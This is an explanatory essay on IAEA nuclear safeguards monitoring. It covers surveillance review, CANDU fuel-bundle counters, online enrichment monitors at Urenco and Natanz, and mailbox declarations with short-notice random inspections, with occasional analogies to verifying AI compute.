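Local storage prevented a loss of evidence at Chornobyl and in the first Zaporizhzhia outage, but both recordings were inside plants that an army had occupied. Signatures could have revealed a changed picture but could not have stopped anyone from destroying or keeping the storage. In Iran, the government withheld recordings from the IAEA. The operator in Ukraine wanted the data links restored and worked to repair them. An operator with something to hide could delay repairs, and the IAEA would have difficulty telling the delay from a real fault.

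Inspectors still had to visit even when the links worked. During the June outages, IAEA head Rafael Grossi stressed that they needed to go to Zaporizhzhia for checks of nuclear material that cannot be done remotely.

### Reviewing pictures in which nothing happens

If each of the 1,359 cameras the IAEA had at the end of 2024 took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 71 million pictures a year. Reviewing them all at one second each would take about 11 people working full time. The IAEA doesn't publish the share of pictures that show nothing of interest, but a rough estimate is possible. If ten cask movements a year passed in front of each camera, and each appeared in six pictures, then 60 of the camera's 52,560 pictures that year would be relevant and the other 99.9 percent would not.

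Review software can skip most of these pictures by flagging only those that differ from the one before. But scenes also change for innocent reasons, such as a worker walking past, a crane moving or a lamp going out. If the software flags 2 percent of the pictures in this example, an inspector has to look at about 1,050 per camera. Only 60 of those matter, so about 94 percent of the flags are false triggers. Unattended radiation counters have the same problem, and the next section gives the formula for false alarms.

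According to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, inspectors used a review program designed for the first digital cameras for more than two decades. The program had become hard to maintain, and review still took up considerable resources. The IAEA completed the core of a replacement in May 2021 and authorized it for use at headquarters. The portable computers that inspectors use to review pictures at the plant needed further testing.

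The number of remote data streams from surveillance systems rose from 255 in 2015 to 775 in 2019, so the IAEA could do more of the review in Vienna. Remote links do not reduce the number of pictures, however, and the IAEA listed the growing volume of pictures among the main problems it expected in 2022–2023.

Machine-learning models can be trained to look for particular objects, such as a cask, and follow them from picture to picture instead of flagging any change. A passing worker should then no longer trigger a flag. To train the models, staff first had to label many old pictures by hand, and they had to do it at headquarters because the pictures are confidential.

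By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. That is about 3 percent of the 231 facilities where it had cameras at the end of 2024. The IAEA described the time saved as substantial but gave no figure. It also did not publish how often the models miss a relevant movement. That rate matters more, because a false trigger takes a few seconds of an inspector's time, while a missed cask could mean a missed diversion.

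In January 2025 the IAEA held a workshop with 30 outside experts on AI. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), said AI had made the review of surveillance footage more efficient, but ruled out letting it replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Its suggestions for later work included models that detect unexpected movements, and software that spots malfunctioning cameras early enough for technicians to repair them before the IAEA loses pictures.

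## Radiation counters that track fuel without an inspector

Unlike a camera, which records everything in front of it, a radiation counter records only a number every few seconds. Software can quickly scan those numbers to check whether spent fuel has passed the counter. An IAEA booklet from the 1980s says inspectors use radiation monitors much like seals, to show whether spent fuel has passed an opening.

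The IAEA relies on these counters most at reactors that refuel while running. A light-water reactor, the most common type, runs for 12 to 18 months and then shuts down for about six weeks for refueling and maintenance. Between shutdowns its vessel stays closed, which a seal can confirm. A CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, holds its fuel in hundreds of horizontal channels, and machines refuel a few channels at a time while it runs. Canada has 19 of them, according to Kanasewich's *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, and there are others in Argentina, China, India, Pakistan, Romania and South Korea.

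Each Canadian reactor adds about 5,000 fuel bundles a year to its storage pools, or about 14 a day (Gao and Desta, 2016, *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*). If a spent bundle held 70 grams of plutonium, an illustrative figure, about 114 bundles would contain a significant quantity. Undercounting one reactor's bundles by 2.3 percent over a year could hide that much.

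### The core discharge monitor

One fueling machine pushes fresh bundles into a channel, and another at the far end collects the spent ones. The core discharge monitor is a set of radiation detectors near the ends of the channels. Fuel that has just left the core is intensely radioactive, so the detectors' count jumps each time bundles come out.

Researchers tried the idea at the Bruce plant in Ontario in the summer of 1987. They put detectors on the trolley that carries the fueling machine and left them unattended for five weeks, taking a reading about every ten seconds. According to *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990; NDA stands for non-destructive assay), each push of two fuel bundles produced a peak three to nine times as high as the surrounding signal. Some peaks had a small bump on the leading edge, where the machine had pulled the bundles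 slightly and pushed them back to make sure they were secure.

The detectors also missed some pushes. A shielded chamber recorded the fueling machine's movements but none of the pushes. Signals from pushes at the opposite face of the reactor barely rose above background, and some of those pushes did not show up at all.

The permanent system at the Darlington plant, also in Ontario, has detectors at both ends of each reactor. *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems* (Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues, 1994) describes four enclosures per reactor, each with two chambers for neutrons and two for gamma rays. The 64 detectors on the plant's four reactors each take a reading every 11 seconds, which adds up to about 45 million readings in total over the 90 days between an inspector's visits. Software discards the statistically insignificant readings, and the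 inspector reviews the rest as graphs.

At Darlington, a separate processor reported faults to a regional office almost immediately, but the measurements stayed at the plant until an inspector collected them. The IAEA could therefore learn of a breakdown within hours, but it might not learn of a missing fuel bundle for up to three months.

The first version was also complicated. *Performance Results from the First Integrated NDA VXI Safeguards System* (Bot and Messner, 1997) reports that it had three main computers and 17 other computerized devices spread over a kilometer, and that its software was expensive and hard to adapt to other plants. The successor can handle one to 96 detectors without a redesign. The first of these newer systems were installed in several plants in early 1997. Some used ordinary reactor control cable, which made installations possible that had been too expensive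 before.

### Telling spent fuel from other radioactive items

Reactor staff also move other radioactive objects, such as worn metal parts. Steel that has spent years near the core contains cobalt-60, which emits strong gamma rays, so an inspector relying on a gamma detector alone could mistake a discarded part for fuel. A neutron detector helps distinguish them because spent fuel also emits neutrons, while the part emits hardly any.

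| Item | Gamma rays | Neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh uranium fuel | Weak | Very few |
| Fresh fuel containing plutonium | Weak | Some |
| Metal part from near the core | Strong | Very few |
| Spent fuel | Strong | Some |

Japan's Fugen reactor had an unattended radiation monitor at each end of the chute between the core and the storage ponds. The larger one combined neutron and gamma detectors to distinguish fresh fuel from spent fuel, according to the *FUGM Hardware Operation Manual* by Wenz, Menlove and colleagues.

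How quickly the signal fades also helps identify its source. At Bruce, the researchers found three groups of radiation with half-lives of about 52 seconds, 16 minutes and 75 minutes, compared with about five years for cobalt-60. A signal that halves within a minute has to come from something that was in a running reactor very recently.

Measuring both gamma rays and neutrons makes cheating harder too. Lead blocks gamma rays well but lets most neutrons through, so anyone hiding a fuel bundle would also need thick neutron shielding.

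### The bundle counter and the direction of travel

The fueling machine delivers spent bundles to a port that leads into the storage pool. A second instrument, the spent-fuel bundle counter, sits at this port. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter for 600 MW CANDU* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) describes tests of an early version on a simulator. This version had four Geiger counters, a microprocessor that interpreted their signals, and a printer that logged each movement.

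With several detectors in a row, the order of the signals shows which way the fuel is moving. If the four counters are labeled A to D from the reactor to the pool, a bundle entering the pool raises the count at A first and at D last, and a bundle leaving it does the reverse. If the signal moves from A to B and then back to A, the bundle turned around and the total should not change. Two detectors are enough. Thorp, a reprocessing plant in England, used a single pair of chambers in the underwater channel that containers of spent fuel moved through.

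The readings have to be frequent enough to separate the peaks. If two detectors are a meter apart and a bundle moves at ten centimeters per second, the peaks come ten seconds apart. Readings taken once a second would show which peak came first, but with one reading a minute both peaks would usually fall into the same reading.

Direction matters because operators sometimes return bundles from the pool to the reactor, as *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer* pointed out. If a bundle went into the pool, came back out and went in again, a counter that could not tell direction would record three bundles, and two would seem to be missing from the pool.

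By the late 1980s most CANDU reactors had bundle counters. The IAEA's first retrofit at a multi-unit station was at Bruce B, whose designers had made no provision for the agency's equipment. *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B* (Ironside and Gordon, 1985) describes the work. Stirling, Allen and Shorey argue in *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program* that the design of the fuel-handling machinery strongly affects both the cost of safeguards and how well they work.

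### Matching the counts with the operator's declaration

The IAEA can compare the operator's declaration with the core discharge monitor's and bundle counter's records of the same fuel. Suppose the operator declares that eight bundles left a channel in the morning and entered the pool in the afternoon. If the machine pushes bundles out in pairs, the core discharge monitor should show four peaks and the bundle counter should show eight bundles entering the pool.

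If the port counter records only six bundles, the other two may still be in the fueling machine, the counter may have missed them, or somebody may have taken them out by another route. To check the last possibility, the IAEA also uses cameras and simple yes/no radiation monitors. *Operational Transparency* (Whitlock and Trask, 2011) shows both in its diagram of a typical CANDU plant.

IAEA software now merges the core and port counts. *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt* (Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1998) describes software at Rokkasho's fuel receipt area in Japan that compares the time and direction of each movement with the declaration and marks it reconciled, partly reconciled or unreconciled. Inspectors can then concentrate on the mismatches.

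### How often noise looks like fuel

Radiation arrives at random, so a detector's count varies even when nothing moves. The standard deviation is the square root of the average background count per reading. Suppose a detector takes a reading every ten seconds, the background averages 100 counts per reading, and the software flags any reading of 140 or more. The standard deviation is then 10, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the background.

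Under the normal approximation, the chance p that background alone reaches the threshold in one reading is about 0.0000317. With t as the length of a reading in seconds, the formula is:

false triggers per day = (86,400 ÷ t) × p = 8,640 × 0.0000317 ≈ 0.27

That is about two false triggers a week. The normal curve understates the chance of unusually high counts, though. Radiation counts follow the Poisson distribution, which gives about 0.8 false triggers a day at the same threshold.

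To reduce this number, the software can require two detectors to reach the threshold in the same reading. If their noise is independent, the formula uses p² instead of p, and false triggers almost disappear. But even a small amount of shared noise, for example from a voltage spike that reaches both detectors, removes most of the benefit.

| Arrangement (threshold 140, ten-second readings) | False triggers |
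|---|---|
| One detector, normal approximation | 0.27 a day |
| One detector, Poisson distribution | 0.8 a day |
| Two independent detectors, normal approximation | One in about 300 years |
| Two independent detectors, Poisson distribution | One in about 38 years |
| Two detectors that share 1 percent of their false triggers | About one a year |
| Two detectors while a nearby source raises both backgrounds to 120 | About ten a day |

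The last two rows use the normal approximation. In the last row, both detectors work perfectly but still produce a false trigger together ten times a day because they respond to the same real radiation.

False triggers also become more frequent as sensors are added. A data center with 10,000 pairs of sensors with these figures would have a false trigger about every 12 days if the noise were independent, and 27 a day if 1 percent of the noise were shared.

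Requiring two detectors to agree also means missing more real events. If a passing item added 60 counts to the background, one detector would miss it about 6 percent of the time, and a pair that had to agree would miss it about 11 percent.

In a reactor vault, the fueling machine's movements can change the signal far more than random noise does. The background at Bruce was about 1,300 counts per second, or 13,000 per ten-second reading, so a threshold four standard deviations above it would be only 3.5 percent higher. The machine's movements would trigger that threshold all the time, and raising it enough to ignore them could miss the weak signals from pushes at the far face. The software therefore has to recognize the shape of a discharge signal as well as its height.

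### Experience in the field

The number of inspection days the counters have saved is hard to estimate. According to the IAEA's 2011 manual, the savings from remote monitoring were hard to measure because it had become part of many safeguards approaches. As an illustrative upper limit, keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at Darlington would take 1,095 person-days a year, about 7 percent of all the days the IAEA spent in the field in 2024, while collecting data every 90 days takes about four visits. But the researchers at Bruce compared their monitor with seals, cameras and short-notice inspections, which would take far fewer days than a permanent inspector.

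*Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024) reported that inspection effort in Canada had fallen significantly, but attributed the drop to the switch to planning safeguards for the state as a whole. Canada still received the third most inspection effort of any state. Whitlock and Trask wrote that CANDU reactors cost the IAEA more than other designs because their fuel moves every day and goes to dry storage more often.

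The clearest figures come from a newer project to monitor those transfers to dry storage with instruments. Kanasewich expected it to take five years and cost several million dollars, and thought it might reduce the need for about 30 unannounced inspections a year. If it cost $5 million and replaced all 30 for ten years, it would cost about $17,000 per avoided inspection. The reactors are all CANDUs, but they differ in age and design, so each site needs different equipment, which adds to the cost.

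The IAEA does not publish how often the counters miscount, but they have trouble at CANDU plants that refuel with a device called a fuel separator, where the older software could not easily convert the signals into a number of bundles. *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, 2021) reports that machine-learning models trained on the neutron and gamma counts improved counting by more than 20 percent. The IAEA chose a decision tree, a model that sorts signals through a series of simple tests, partly because people can see how it reached its answer. An improvement that large suggests the older software had been miscounting many bundles at these plants, though it does not show how many bundles either method gets wrong.

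Detector failures are also poorly documented. Klosterbuer and colleagues listed unattended systems at several kinds of plants that had run for a combined 122 years by March 1994, but they did not say how many failures had occurred. Naito and Rundquist, in *Technological developments and safeguards instrumentation*, wrote that the core discharge monitor had performed well. Its detectors had to last as long as the reactor because technicians could rarely reach them, so the designers installed enough spares to cover individual failures. According to the IAEA's plan for 2022–2023, unattended systems kept recording while technicians could not travel during the Covid-19 pandemic, and staff later recovered the data from plants without remote links.

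The same plan said the method for detecting tampering with the systems' cabinets was obsolete and urgently needed replacing. The long cables between detectors and cabinets have the same weakness as the hot-cell cameras' cables. The IAEA planned to test a device for checking them in the field in mid-2023.

At one point in the Bruce test, the detectors recorded a huge signal that did not look like a push. The fuel-handling staff explained that the machine, full of spent fuel, had come down onto the trolley and traveled beside the detectors to the storage area. The explanation came from the inspected party, but the data supported it, because the radiation decayed during the trip as it would from a load that stayed in the same position relative to the detectors. The IAEA can also check a plant's own operating records, though Whitlock and Trask noted that in practice it did so only when something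 did not fit.

### After the bundle has passed

A bundle counter records when a bundle enters the pool but not whether it stays there, so the IAEA also needs cameras over the pool and seals on the stacks of bundles. If those fail, it has to check the fuel again. *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement* (Arlt, Madueme and colleagues, 1988) called moving spent bundles to check them an extreme burden on both the IAEA and the state. After seven to ten years, the bundles go to dry storage, and continuity of knowledge can also break while staff load them. In 2016, Canada had more than 2,000 dry storage containers and was adding more every week.

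A count of fuel bundles also cannot show whether each bundle is complete. If someone removed some of the fuel rods, the rest might still be radioactive enough to count as a bundle. The IAEA's 1980s booklet listed two other tricks for light-water reactors: replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing assemblies from another plant to fill a gap. Inspectors measured a sample of the fuel to detect dummies and visited both plants at the same time to detect borrowing. A counter at a data center's loading dock could similarly show that ten racks had left, but not whether they still held their chips or what those chips had been computing.

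Whitlock and Trask proposed filling some of these gaps with the plant's own data. A CANDU reactor's control system already records temperatures, pressures, neutron levels and the position of the fueling machines. IAEA software could use these to work out what refueling to expect, compare that with the observed fuel movements, and reduce hundreds of signals to fewer than ten warning flags. The signals are hard to authenticate because they come from the operator's instruments. Whitlock and Trask hoped that hundreds of interrelated signals would be hard to fake consistently. That is plausible for a crude forgery, but an operator that knows its own reactor well and can simulate it would have a better chance of faking them.

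## Enrichment plants, where the machinery must stay secret

At CANDU reactors, the IAEA counts solid fuel bundles, which operators don't mind inspectors seeing. At an enrichment plant, the uranium moves through pipes as a gas, and the machines that process it are secret.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, explains that enrichment plants usually feed a gas, uranium hexafluoride, into fast-spinning centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. The enriched gas is called the product, and the depleted remainder is called the tails.

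A better centrifuge is worth a lot of money. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) reports that Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, had developed a fourth generation of centrifuges that each did about ten times the work of a first-generation machine. The same machines can also make bomb material. By the standard formula, producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (25 kg of uranium-235) from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort, if the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235. Nearly three quarters of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, an ordinary reactor grade. An inspector who learned how to build a good centrifuge would therefore know something useful to both competitors and would-be nuclear states.

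### The bargain over access

Disagreements about how much inspectors could see delayed a model safeguards approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. They reached their conclusion on 4 February 1983.

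Under the approach outlined in Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, inspectors measure what enters and leaves the plant and do most of their work outside the cascade halls. They may also enter the halls without warning, a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. The project called this limited-frequency unannounced access. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* adds that the rules were to apply equally to all the technology holders, so no company would have to open its halls more than its competitors did.

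Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used released government documents to show that even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned Urenco's technology, struggled to agree on a common position in the talks. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo. The six governments agreed on technical measures without resolving their disagreement over whether safeguards should look for undeclared activities at all.

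Baker and colleagues, who worked for Urenco, described the result after about nine years. Inspectors visited every month to check accounts and seals, and verified the whole inventory once a year. In the halls, they compared the pipework with drawings and photographs to check for changes, which were easier to notice because the cascades were nearly identical. The photographs stayed at the plant, under the inspectors' seal so that the operator could not swap them. A data center operator that considers its rack layout secret could accept the same arrangement.

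### Weighing the cylinders

Uranium arrives at the plant in steel cylinders and leaves in others. Electronic scales called load cells sit under the stations where the cylinders are emptied or filled. In *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues proposed recording the cylinders' weights continuously to check whether the plant was running as declared.

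Weighing alone can miss diverted uranium. Suppose a plant makes a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent from natural uranium, with tails of 0.25 percent. The operator could draw off 100 kg of product before it reaches the scales and add 100 kg of undeclared natural uranium to the tails to make up the weight.

| | Honest plant: uranium (kg) | Honest plant: uranium-235 (kg) | Swap: uranium (kg) | Swap: uranium-235 (kg) |
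|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in | 8,134 | 57.8 | 8,134 | 57.8 |
| Product out | 1,000 | 40.0 | 900 | 36.0 |
| Tails out | 7,134 | 17.8 | 7,234 | 18.5 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

The total weight balances in both cases. To find the missing 3.3 kg, the IAEA also has to know the enrichment of each stream.

In *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer simulated continuous weighing under two diversion scenarios, and the weighing detected both. They had no experimental results, and a simple simulation leaves out the drifting scales and interrupted fills of a real plant.

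### Yes-or-no monitors

The first enrichment instruments were built to show only whether the gas was low-enriched. Inspectors most needed to know this, and a yes-or-no answer reveals little about how well the centrifuges perform. At Capenhurst, Urenco's British plant, inspectors used a portable detector on cascade pipes. Such detectors needed long measurements and often liquid nitrogen for cooling. In the narrow pipes of early plants, uranium deposits on the walls also gave off a much stronger signal than the gas.

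The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) stayed mounted on the pipe. It counted gamma rays from uranium-235 and estimated the gas pressure by shining X-rays from a small radioactive source through the pipe. A version with eight detectors began monitoring eight Capenhurst cascades in July 1992. Urenco's staff reported that it confirmed low enrichment whenever the cascades were running and detected when the gas stopped.

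They also worried about false alarms, because a wrong "not confirmed" signal would take both sides a lot of work to clear up and would cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. The monitor therefore calculated an upper bound three standard deviations above its reading, and this bound had to stay in the low-enriched range. On one newly started cascade, deposits produced more than twice as much signal as the gas, and the calibration settings had to be corrected at a later visit.

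CEMO's radioactive source also had to be replaced from time to time, and each detector covered only one cascade, while a large modern plant may have sixty or more. At Almelo, Urenco tried a detector on a pipe that carried gas from several cascades, which would save money. But an operator could then draw off gas between a cascade and the detector, so the IAEA would need cameras or seals along that stretch.

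### The online enrichment monitor

The IAEA's newer instrument, the Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM), produces a percentage. NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), a post by the US nuclear security agency that paid for much of the work, traces it to an agreement under which the United States monitored the dilution of Russian weapon uranium. The monitor clamps onto the outside of a pipe and calculates:

E = K × (R − B) × T ÷ P

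- E is the enrichment, the percentage of the uranium that is uranium-235.
- R is the rate at which the detector counts gamma rays around 186 kiloelectronvolts, an energy typical of uranium-235.
- B is the background, the part of that rate that does not come from the gas.
- T is the gas temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.
- P is the gas pressure.
- K is a constant for the particular pipe and detector, which technicians find by measuring gas of known enrichment.

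R − B is proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in front of the detector. P ÷ T is proportional to the total amount of gas there, because a gas becomes denser under pressure and less dense when heated. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of uranium-235.

*On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gives constants for calculating the enrichment of gas in a narrow steel pipe. With one of these constants, gas at 20 °C and 40 torr (about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure) that produces 9.6 counts per second above background has a calculated enrichment of 3.68 percent. If the pressure doubles, the count doubles and the result stays the same. If the gas warms by 10 °C but the calculation still assumes 20 °C, the result falls to 3.56 percent.

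Longer counting reduces the random error. The background in that setup was about 12 counts per second, so the error is about 2 percent of the value after ten minutes and about 0.6 percent after two hours. Gas enriched to 20 percent would produce over 50 counts per second above background, which the monitor could distinguish from reactor-grade gas within a minute.

B is the hardest term to determine because uranium stuck to the pipe wall emits the same gamma rays as the gas (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability*). In one simulation, an old pipe carrying gas enriched to 3 percent gave 35 counts per second, 10 of them from the wall. Without a correction, the monitor would have read 4.2 percent.

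The correction relies on the pressure changes that occur when plants fill cylinders. When staff connect an empty, cold cylinder, the pressure in the pipe drops and then climbs for hours. The gas signal rises with the pressure, while the wall signal stays the same. Plotting the count rate against gas density gives a straight line, whose slope shows the enrichment and whose value at zero density is the background. This works only if the pressure changes enough and the enrichment stays constant while it does.

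Operators accept this monitor more easily than one inside the cascade halls because it sits outside them, where technicians can also reach it, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016). It is mounted after a pump that raises the gas pressure, and companies are less secretive about the pressure there than near the cascades. However, some versions rely on the operator's own pressure gauge, which the operator could falsify. If the true pressure were 10 torr and the gauge reported 55, gas enriched to 20 percent would appear to be below 3.67 percent. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants* reports that the IAEA wants a way to measure density without the operator's signal.

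### How accurate the monitor is

The Oak Ridge team ran gas at five enrichments, from 0.71 to 93.7 percent, through a test loop over two weeks in August 2014. They set the calibration constant with the 4.62 percent gas, checked it against the others, and reported that it was consistent. But the measured enrichment depended on the method used to turn the detector's signal into a count. It ranged from 5.5 to 6.0 percent for the 6.0 percent gas at its highest pressure, and from 93 to 100 percent for the 93.7 percent gas. Measurements with errors this large would easily distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material, but they couldn't be used to trace a few missing kilograms. In simulated data with difficult backgrounds, the error stayed below 1 percent.

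There is less evidence from working plants. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a presentation by Los Alamos National Laboratory and Urenco about a forerunner, reported that readings were normally accurate to within 1 percent of the value, with some jumps. Such trials depend on the company's goodwill, and *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO* (2014) notes that company policies, such as those on IT security, can limit what inspectors install.

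The IAEA's targets were errors of 1 percent for product, 2 percent for feed and 3 percent for tails. With the figures in the table above, these give a combined uncertainty of about 1.3 kg of uranium-235 per tonne of product, so the missing 3.3 kg would be detectable, but not by a wide margin. A plant with a capacity of a million separative work units a year makes about 170 tonnes of such product. If the errors stayed the same all year instead of averaging out, they would add up to about 230 kg of uranium-235, or about three significant quantities of low-enriched uranium at 75 kg each. This is why the IAEA still sends samples to laboratories.

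Distinguishing the deposits from the gas also takes expert analysts and adds uncertainty, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). PNNL has built a smaller prototype whose detectors view the pipe through two kinds of opening, so it can measure gas and deposits separately in real time. PNNL took the prototype to a test center in Britain, where deposits will build up over months.

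### Natanz, 2016 to 2021

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67 percent. At the Natanz Fuel Enrichment Plant, Iran could keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, in 30 cascades, as IAEA (2016) confirmed when the deal took effect. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* estimates that an IR-1 produces about 0.8 separative work units a year. All 5,060 together could produce about 4,000 units a year, less than needed to enrich one significant quantity from natural uranium to weapon grade.

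The IAEA installed its first online monitor at an Iranian enrichment plant in January 2016. Until then inspectors had relied on samples, and a result took three weeks or longer, mostly because the sample had to travel from Iran to Austria. That used up most of the month within which the IAEA aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium. The new monitor measured enrichment around the clock. Its parts sat in sealed boxes connected by special tubing, with a paint that would show tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet calculated the results, stored them and transmitted them encrypted, and the system could run on batteries.

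The IAEA kept taking some samples because laboratory results were more precise. It did not publish an accuracy figure for Natanz. If the monitor met the 1 percent target, a reading at the limit would be uncertain by about 0.04 percentage points. That is too small to matter for detecting a move toward weapon grade, but it could matter in a dispute over whether Iran had slightly exceeded the limit.

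The monitor was one part of a much larger effort. In a report reprinted by Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, the IAEA said that Iran had followed the enrichment plan it had submitted, that stored centrifuges had remained under continuous monitoring, and that inspectors had regular access to the whole plant, daily if they asked. The monitor provided the enrichment level for these findings, but people still had to count the machines. When Iran began enriching above 3.67 percent in July 2019, the IAEA confirmed it the same day with the online monitors and also took samples.

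Verification was still expensive with these instruments. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) put the added cost of verifying the deal at €9.2 million a year and said the number of staff working on Iran had more than doubled since before 2014. The arrangement lasted until Iran stopped carrying out the deal in February 2021, as a later section describes.

### Misusing a few centrifuges

A monitor measures only the gas that flows past it. An operator could keep every reading consistent with its declarations while using a few cascades for undeclared enrichment, feeding them from a cylinder missing from the accounts and removing the enriched gas before it reaches a monitor or a scale.

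In a large plant, a few cascades are enough to make material for a weapon. One percent of a million separative work units a year is 10,000, enough to make nearly two significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium. Each significant quantity would take about six tonnes of uranium, less than one standard feed cylinder holds. The missing output might not attract attention, because Urenco's cascades ran about 99 percent of the time and an operator could pass off a 1 percent loss as ordinary downtime.

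Inspectors address this mainly through unannounced visits. To make highly enriched uranium efficiently, the operator would probably have to connect cascades differently, and inspectors could compare the pipes with the sealed photographs. They can also measure cascade pipes with portable detectors. They wipe surfaces with cloths as well, because a little uranium escapes from pipes and settles as dust. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of single particles, so an operator that has only ever declared 4 percent would have trouble explaining a particle at 60 percent. Baker and colleagues wrote that a cascade settles into a new enrichment level within hours, so an operator warned a day ahead might restore the normal settings, but removing all the dust is much harder.

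Unannounced visits also help inspectors check the instruments' data. At one plant, a system now lets inspectors verify the contents of every product and tails cylinder, but unannounced visits remain essential to confirm that the data recorded without inspectors present are genuine and typical of how the plant runs.

Dust is much less useful for detecting extra reactor-grade uranium made from undeclared feed, because the particles look like those from declared production. The operator could then finish the enrichment in a small secret plant, since most of the work would already be done. The movement of cylinders is the most likely sign of this extra production, and inspectors have to arrive before the operator can move the cylinders, so the IAEA added short-notice random inspections.

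## Mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections

Short-notice random inspections work best when the operator has already committed to a record it cannot change. The IAEA has combined the two mostly at plants that make reactor fuel, where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride arrive and finished fuel assemblies leave all year round. Under its older rules, the IAEA normally made five visits per accounting period (usually a year) to verify these flows at a plant using low-enriched uranium, and one more to verify the stock. An operator that knew the dates could divert uranium right after a visit and ship dummy assemblies to a cooperating customer before the next one, so inspectors would never be in the building at the same time as a false item.

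### How the procedure works

The days and the seven-day holding time in this example are illustrative.

1. The plant finishes a fuel assembly on Monday. On Tuesday, staff enter its serial number and uranium content in a mailbox, which the IAEA controls. They can add entries but not change old ones. The mailbox can be a sealed computer at the plant or an email address.
2. The plant keeps the assembly on site for seven days after the entry.
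3. The IAEA has drawn its inspection dates at random and gives the plant little or no warning. This time the inspectors arrive on Friday.
4. They copy the mailbox entries, list every item still within its holding time, pick some at random and put temporary seals on them.
5. They measure the chosen items and compare the results with the entries.

An operator that has diverted uranium must either reveal the loss in its mailbox declaration or make a false one. It cannot change the declaration afterward, and inspectors may measure the declared item on any of the next seven days. An AI company could similarly commit to logs of its computing before any inspection.

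The method lets inspectors draw conclusions about items they never saw. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) lists three conditions for this. Every item must have a chance of being picked, so the plant has to hold them. The operator must declare each item's content before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Nobody may alter a chosen item before inspectors measure it.

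### The trial in South Carolina

Researchers at the US Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed the method in 1984 for a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, according to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006). By 1990 the IAEA was investigating it at a US fuel plant and at Canada's CANDU reactors.

The best-documented trial ran for six months in 1993 at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminum box. Staff could reach the floppy disk drive, but the keyboard was locked inside. Every working day they inserted a disk with new entries, which the computer dated automatically, and they also faxed the data to Vienna. The mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 assemblies.

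Inspectors arrived without notice eight times between March and August. They needed about three hours on average to identify the assemblies they would check, including 75 minutes for the plant to supply its stock list. Each inspection lasted two or three days. About 160 assemblies were in stock on a typical visit, but only about 24 were still within the planned holding time. Inspectors checked the tags on these, tested about three for gamma rays, and measured about two with a neutron collar, a detector that fits around the assembly and measures its uranium-235.

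The declarations worked well. Staff made about 80 percent of the entries one day after the event and another 15 percent after three days, mostly because nobody submitted data at weekends. The plant was supposed to hold each assembly for seven days, later reduced to four, but it packed about 20 percent of them within four days of production and about 40 percent within seven. Fishbone and colleagues attributed this to the plant's operational needs.

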